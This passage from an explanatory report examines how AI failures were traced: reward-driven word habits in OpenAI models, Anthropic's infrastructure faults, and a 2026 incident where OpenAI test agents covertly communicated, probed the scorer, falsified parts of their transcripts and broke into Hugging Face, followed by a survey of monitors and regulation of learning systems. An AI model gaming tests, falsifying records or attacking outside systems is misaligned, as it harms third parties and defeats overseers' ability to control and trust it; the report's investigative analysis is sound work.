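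This did not explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI measured how often the words appeared during training with and without those instructions, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions had tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without them might have risen from 0.01% to almost 0.03%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. It also found many creature words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. Since developers reuse models' outputs as training examples, a habit can pass from one model to the next.

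These comparisons make the explanation much stronger than the one for GPT-4o. They do not quite prove it, because answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the word "goblin" and scoring the answer again. It also did not report training a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. It is unclear when the habit began and how much of its spread came from reused answers.

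OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first clearly saw the pattern. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. For its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

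### Worse answers from an unchanged model

A model's answers can also get worse when training has not changed the model. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the models. These faults were outside the weights, so a fingerprint of the weights would not have revealed them.

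| Fault | When it affected users | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | From 5 August, with the main fix on 4 September | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Misconfigured servers sometimes produced very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer |
| Compiler bug | Late August to 12 September | The software sometimes lost the most probable next token |

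The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed work among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one person could get a series of bad answers while another noticed nothing.

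A fault this rare hardly changes an average score. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, and the wrong server reduces this to 40%. If 0.8% of the questions go to that server, the overall score falls by only

0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points.

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. At 16%, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which is easy to detect, but only if the test questions are routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also says that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer can miss the damage.

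The compiler bug was the hardest to trace. A compiler translates programs into instructions for a particular chip, in this case Google's TPU. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 after noticing that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on what the program did just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were running. The engineers isolated it in a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on the TPU.

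Privacy rules slowed the search. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a fault. Anthropic must have kept some record of routing, since it later calculated how many requests had been misrouted. But it had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, it did not immediately suspect that day's change to the servers.

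A notice of 9 September, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), listed two faults, one affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had identified the root causes. The post-mortem five days later qualified the claim about Sonnet 4. Anthropic had confirmed the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where it reversed the change as a precaution.

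### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident did not involve a product update. OpenAI was testing a new research model on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but many of them communicated through an improvised message board.

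The warnings began weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know about the message board.

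Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the break-in to one of its models on 20 July, a day after a security alert on its own systems.

OpenAI then let three outside investigators examine its records on site for a total of six days. Two were from the evaluator METR and one was from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. In that week, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

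The investigators could establish this because they had both the messages and the agents' transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 80 selected transcripts, then some 200 more. To check whether these were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they found only three in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided a much larger set, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had sent them, and six more to a likely author. They estimated that the transcripts now covered slightly over 90% of the activity.

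The additional transcripts showed that "PHASEONE", which the investigators had thought was a stage of a joint project, was an agent's name. It usually referred to one agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed a result the recorded command had not produced. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. All the false entries they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

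The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent checked a clock. If an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 15:00 at entry 220, they would place entry 160 at 14:30. The investigators tested this method against exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. Some transcripts also ended early or had lost activity when an agent's virtual machine was reset. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why.

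Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved had run on the same model. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had written an innocuous description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. The investigators checked what they could by hand but doubted that they would have noticed if the model had lied.

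### Why the agents did it

The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. METR had an AI agent label the reasons given in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the test, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
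| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal answers, but OpenAI described looking up solutions as a primary motive. The counts don't show which account is right, because at least 86 of the 100 agents gave both reasons. When the AI agent labeling them picked one main motive for each, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. These labels cover only the reasons the agents wrote down, and METR did not have time to check them in detail. METR also considered the two motives hard to separate, because an agent might read an earlier attempt to copy its solution or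 to learn how the scorer had judged it.

Some independent evidence supports the view that apparently impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

METR's investigation did not cover how training produced such behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. OpenAI used automated monitors to review earlier training and found that, during a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and communicated more often without authorisation. OpenAI wrote that reinforcing the probing "may have contributed" to the incident, and it believed that the communication had grown out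 of training agents to work in teams. In the goblin case, OpenAI had compared the rewards for similar outputs with and without the habit, but it published no such comparison for this incident. Outsiders could not experiment on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

OpenAI tested safeguards in an evaluation designed after the incident and found that using ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less frequent. It also calculated that its current monitoring of written reasoning, which had not covered these evaluations, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

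### Which evidence decided each case

| Case | First sign | Time taken | Deciding evidence | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Testers' unease before release | 3 days to recognise the problem, 8 to publish a tentative cause | Restoring the old version | Which changes were responsible |
| Goblins | A safety researcher's observation | About 4 months until the first fix | Counts by personality and comparisons of rewards | How much each route spread the habit |
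| Worse answers from Claude | Users' complaints | 38 days to identify the causes | Reversing changes, and code that reproduced the compiler bug | Whether the compiler bug affected Sonnet 4 |
| Hugging Face break-in | A team's observation in late May | About 8 weeks to connect OpenAI's agents with the break-in | Messages matched with transcripts | Motives, and the role of training |

Logs were most useful for establishing who had done what. To find a cause, developers needed a comparison in which only one thing differed, such as the same code running on two chips. They could conclude less when more things differed at once, as in the GPT-4o rollback. None of these explanations relied on tracing circuits inside a model or estimating the influence of individual training examples.

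In all four cases, people noticed something before the developer understood there was a serious problem, but their first observations did not lead to a quick repair. Acting on every observation would take a lot of work, and most complaints about a popular product probably have nothing to do with a new fault. But developers could at least record each observation with the model version and the latest changes, a link Anthropic lacked.

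### Failures that never get a post-mortem

These cases are a biased sample because developers can explain only the problems they find, and they usually choose whether to publish the explanations. Willison (2025) thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything about GPT-4o's flattery, which was already a big story. Anthropic wrote that it doesn't typically share so much technical detail. If a developer's software had 100 faults, and the developer noticed 40, explained 20 and published ten of those explanations, every fault in its published record would have an explanation, even though it had explained only a fifth of all the faults.

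Some faults are also much easier to find than others. Anyone can search for "goblin" or for Thai characters in an English answer, but you can't search for a single word to find out whether a model has become slightly too willing to agree with a user's medical theory. A fault that affects few people may never attract enough complaints to be noticed.

There are more incidents than detailed explanations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies besides the Hugging Face one. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers, who would still depend on the companies' cooperation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public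 information from the report. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that, in some drafting and redaction decisions, it had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again.

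## How can a system be allowed to learn when its behaviour cannot be mapped?

A developer can withdraw a flattering chatbot after a few days and undo most of the damage. Software that flies an aircraft or monitors a patient has to be safe before anyone relies on it, but if it learns, nobody can list everything it might do. Engineers and regulators have three substitutes for such a list. With a lender's model, for example, a regulator could make the lender freeze the model and submit each new version for approval. It could approve in advance a plan that sets out which changes the lender may make and which tests they must pass. Or it could let the model learn from every loan while a simpler program checks the results and takes over if they break a limit.

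A frozen model is the easiest to check but the slowest to improve. The FAA notes that developers can release updates only as often as they can assure the safety of each one. If that takes three months, a fault found in January stays in use until April, unless the operator switches the system off. A plan approved in advance shortens the delay, but only for changes that someone foresaw. Learning under supervision removes the delay, provided that engineers can state the limits precisely and have a safe fallback.

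### A simple program that supervises a complicated one

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, an influential design for using software that nobody can fully verify. A complex controller runs the system unless something goes wrong. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify that it keeps the system safe. A monitor, also simple enough to verify, switches between the two. Sha later cited the Boeing 777 as an example of a similar approach. Its normal flight controls were new and highly optimised, while its backup used control laws based on those of the older 747.

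The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse cart towards a wall, and the simple controller does nothing but brake. The monitor checks the cart every T seconds. It can safely leave the learned controller in charge until the next check only if

d > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

where d is the distance to the wall, v the cart's speed, a the strongest acceleration the motor can produce and b the deceleration when braking. The first two terms give the distance the cart could cover before the next check. The last is its stopping distance from the speed it could have reached by then.

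For a cart moving at 4 metres per second, with a = 1, b = 2 and a check every tenth of a second, the right-hand side is 0.4 + 0.005 + 4.2, or about 4.6 metres. The monitor brakes once the gap is that small. If it checked every half second, it would have to brake at 7.2 metres.

This formula does not include the learned controller's weights. Whatever the controller learns, it cannot make the motor accelerate faster than *a*, so the guarantee covers every current and future version of the controller. Engineers can also trace the monitor and the brake from requirement to code in the traditional way, because people wrote every rule in them.

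In the mid-2000s, NASA flew a modified, piloted F-15 with a neural network meant to help the aircraft cope with damage. The control software compared the aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot's commands should have produced, and the network's weights changed in flight to reduce the difference. Engineers limited the corrections the network could make, and the pilot could return to the conventional controls.

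John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that, in a series of tests simulating a jammed tail surface, learning generally improved how the aircraft's nose responded to the pilot's commands. But the aircraft also tended towards rolling oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. Limits on the network's commands cannot rule this out, because a pilot and a network can amplify each other's corrections even when both stay within their limits.

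### What a monitor cannot catch

The FAA lists this kind of supervision as a research topic. For any such system, it wants to know whether the engineers designed the monitor's model of the situation correctly, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why the backup isn't in charge all the time if it can guarantee safety.

The last question is easy to answer for the cart, because a cart that always brakes avoids walls but makes no deliveries. In other cases, the backup may do the job nearly as well as the learned controller, and then the benefit of learning may not justify the added risk.

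The other two questions are harder. The monitor's calculation assumes that the cart can brake at 2 metres per second squared. On a wet floor it might manage only 1. The monitor would still not apply the brakes until the gap was about 4.6 metres, and the cart could hit the wall at 2.9 metres per second. A faulty distance sensor would have a similar effect.

Learning can make such errors more dangerous. If training rewards deliveries per hour, the controller will tend to learn to run right up to the limit, because braking late saves time. Safety then depends on the assumption about the brakes on every trip, whereas a cautious driver would seldom have relied on it.

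A monitor also enforces only the limits someone wrote down. Suppose the lender's monitor rejects any update that would make the income weight negative and keeps the previous weights. This would have blocked the update from B's default, and A would have received the second loan. But at half the learning rate, B's default moves the weights to 0.16 and −0.68. The income weight is still positive, so the monitor accepts the update. A's score becomes 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.36, and the program refuses A. An applicant's income now has to be more than 4.25 times their debt, up from 1.5 times originally.

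The lender could limit that ratio too, once somebody had thought of it. But rejecting updates can discard accurate evidence. B did default, and a lender that ignores defaults while continuing to learn from repayments will gradually become too generous.

Monitors for language models usually lack the features that make Simplex reliable. Engineers can't express most of the limits as formulas, so the monitor is often another learned model, or a probe that may become less accurate after an update. The fallback may be a refusal, which can harm someone who needs urgent help. Some monitors have no automatic fallback and only alert people, who may let the system continue, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face break-in.

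### Aviation regulators favour frozen models

The FAA treats learning in use as a research topic and gives it a lower priority than frozen models. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency expected work on assuring systems that learn in use to remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical frozen models might be possible in three to five years. The agency is concerned that a system could learn something inaccurate in service and no longer be as safe as when it was approved. It suggests that learning systems may eventually need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

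Even for frozen models, the FAA wants companies to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm. Companies can gain experience with experimental aircraft and small drones before similar software goes into an airliner.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a firmer rule. It published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to the agency's statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". Developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through a documented process. Operators would monitor the system in service to find problems, not to train it while it runs.

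These rules are not yet in force. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) gives reasons similar to the FAA's, including the difficulty of connecting learned behaviour with requirements. It wants authorities to ask developers how they will detect drift and unexpected behaviour after release, which matters for a frozen model too.

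In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human user present. A developer can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before it flies, so the extension doesn't mean that EASA now accepts learning in use.

Industry is writing a technical standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to go with such rules. Its first version will cover only frozen models trained on examples with correct answers, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The group also plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with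 a target date of June 2027.

### Approving a plan of changes in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than the aviation agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency's system evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires a new application. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves together with the device.

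The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. One of the agency's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | How it could apply to the alarm software |
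|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether people or software will carry it out | Retrain the model on more patient data |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the update, with the results it must achieve | False alarms must fall significantly, and the share of real emergencies detected must stay within a set margin of the original device's |
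| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | Fewer needless alarms, against the risk of missing an emergency |

The FDA leaves the numbers in this example open. Suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points. A retrained version detects 89% of the emergencies in a test. This looks good enough, but the manufacturer has to show that the true rate is probably above 87%. With 500 emergencies in the test, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence range is

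0.89 − 1.645 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 500) ≈ 0.867

so the update fails. With 1,000 emergencies the lower end is 0.874, and it passes.

The manufacturer always compares the new version with the original device, so small losses can't accumulate over many updates.

The plan does not cover improvements that nobody expected. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer discovers that a retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to promote the device for this purpose, because the plan contained no tests for predictions. A listed change can also fall outside the plan. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carries out a planned update but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new application.

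In principle, the plan can allow a device to learn without human review of each update. The FDA allows plans to cover updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. It also allows versions to differ between hospitals if the plan explains which local conditions justify the differences. A device that adapted monthly in 200 hospitals would have 2,400 versions a year, so the manufacturer would have to record which version was used for each patient. The FDA asks manufacturers how users will learn which version produced a result, and whether there are criteria for restoring an earlier one.

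But open-ended learning would be hard to fit into such a plan. The FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its original intended use. The current version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts.

Few manufacturers have used the option so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the researchers' view that the low uptake may be a "missed opportunity" and that unidentified barriers remain.

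The low figure doesn't show that the plans work badly. The FDA issued its first final guidance only in December 2024, so manufacturers had to work from a draft for most of the period. Some may not have planned any major changes. The public records are also incomplete. For devices with plans, they include a list of changes in 90% of cases, a protocol in 83% and an impact assessment in 72%.

Approving a plan also does not show how well the device will perform afterwards. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has asked the FDA whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices in use, and that the FDA has asked the public how best to measure their performance. As of June 2026, the agency did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots.

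### Learning within declared limits under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no general ban on systems that learn while in use. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for assessing people's creditworthiness, so those duties would apply to the lender if it operated in the EU.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly to help identify risks and substantial changes. The article leaves most of the technical detail open, and a standard such as the draft ISO/IEC 24970 could help fill it in.

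Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. The lender, which learns only from the loans it makes, could approve a random one in 50 of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. It would lose money on those who defaulted, but the model would learn from results that its own decisions had not filtered.

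Article 43 contains the EU's version of a change plan. A substantially modified system normally needs a new assessment of whether it meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the original assessment.

The lender could declare, for example, that its income weight will stay between 0.3 and 0.5 and its debt weight between −0.7 and −0.5. B's default would move both weights outside these ranges. The article does not specify how narrow the ranges have to be. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the company that sets the ranges also judges whether they are good enough.

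None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In aviation, the AI Act instead works through the EU's aviation law, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act. The EU could therefore allow a lender's model to learn within declared limits while barring an aircraft's model from learning in flight.

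### Is tested performance enough?

Many pilots object to opaque systems even when they are frozen. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots in Europe, and the international pilots' federation IFALPA consider "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions. They argue that calling a system AI should not lower the standard of scrutiny.

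Developers can meet some of this demand now. ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct what a system displayed to a pilot at any time, and a good log makes that possible. Understanding the processing is much harder. Taken literally, the demand would exclude the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, even though researchers have proved that these networks obey several safety rules. The FAA accepts that neural networks break the traditional chain of requirements, but it is looking for other evidence instead of ruling them out.

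The opposing view is that a system needs to work reliably, and careful tests can establish this without an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and this was reasonable because they could observe its effects. London argued that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, a plausible explanation can be a worse guide than measured accuracy. The FAA's roadmap is partly compatible with this view, since it proposes an industry standard for black-box testing of learned systems where such testing is adequate.

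The comparison with aspirin supports frozen models better than learning ones. A tablet in the pharmacy contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, but a model that has learned since its trial is no longer the version that was tested. The trial results may not apply to it unless something like a change plan limits how far the two versions can differ.

The amount of testing needed depends on how rare failures have to be. For large airliners, regulators expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to complete them. For less serious failures, where one in 100,000 hours may be acceptable, engineers would need 300,000 hours, which 100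 aircraft could complete in a year by flying 3,000 hours each. Each significant change to the model could require the testing to start again.

Tests alone can therefore justify an advisory tool but not the sole control of an airliner. For the most critical functions, engineers need something besides tests, such as a proof about the network or a verified backup. They can provide either without explaining how the network arrives at each output, so the pilots' associations would probably still object.

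Developers can sometimes avoid choosing between a readable model and an accurate one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models they can read for high-stakes decisions, and that these are often as accurate as opaque ones on well-organised data. Loan applications are data of this kind. Whether readable models can match opaque ones is still disputed for tasks that use less organised data, such as camera images of a runway.

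### Who is responsible for what a system learns?

Traceability also matters for deciding who should answer for harm. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could predict its behaviour and had enough control over it, as the maker of an ordinary machine usually does. If a machine changes its own rules in use, its maker and its operator may both lack this foresight and control, so it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

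The lender's case shows one weakness in this argument. Nobody could have known that B would default, but the designer chose how much one default could change the weights. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the weights would have moved to 0.352 and −0.616. A's score would have been 0.704 − 0.616 = 0.088, and the program would have approved the loan. Designers can be responsible for the learning rate, the limits and the absence of a monitor, even if they cannot predict individual decisions. The gap is more serious when a system causes harm despite precautions that were reasonable at the time.

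The FAA says an AI system "is not accountable for anything". The designer and the maintainer are accountable unless the law places responsibility elsewhere. As automation takes over tasks from pilots, responsibility for those tasks shifts to the system's designer. The agency avoids describing AI as a copilot or crew member because that could suggest that the software shares responsibility.

This settles who has to answer, but Matthias might still consider it unfair. The FAA also expects a designer to provide assurance that a system is acceptable before it flies, and it won't approve a system that learns in use if the designer can't do this. The agency avoids much of the gap by keeping such systems out of aircraft, one of the two options Matthias described.

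The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA warn that unclear liability for decisions shared with software could lead people to protect themselves from blame instead of seeking the best outcome. For example, a pilot might follow a recommendation against their own judgement because overriding it would be harder to defend afterwards. The associations want AI to present options with its level of confidence, and the pilot to choose. They argue that as long as pilots remain accountable, pilots need a matching degree of control and understanding.

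The law can also require compensation without finding anyone at fault. A revised EU directive on product liability covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts judging whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. An injured patient would not have to show that the manufacturer could have predicted what the device learned, only that the device was defective and caused the injury. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help A, who lost only a loan.
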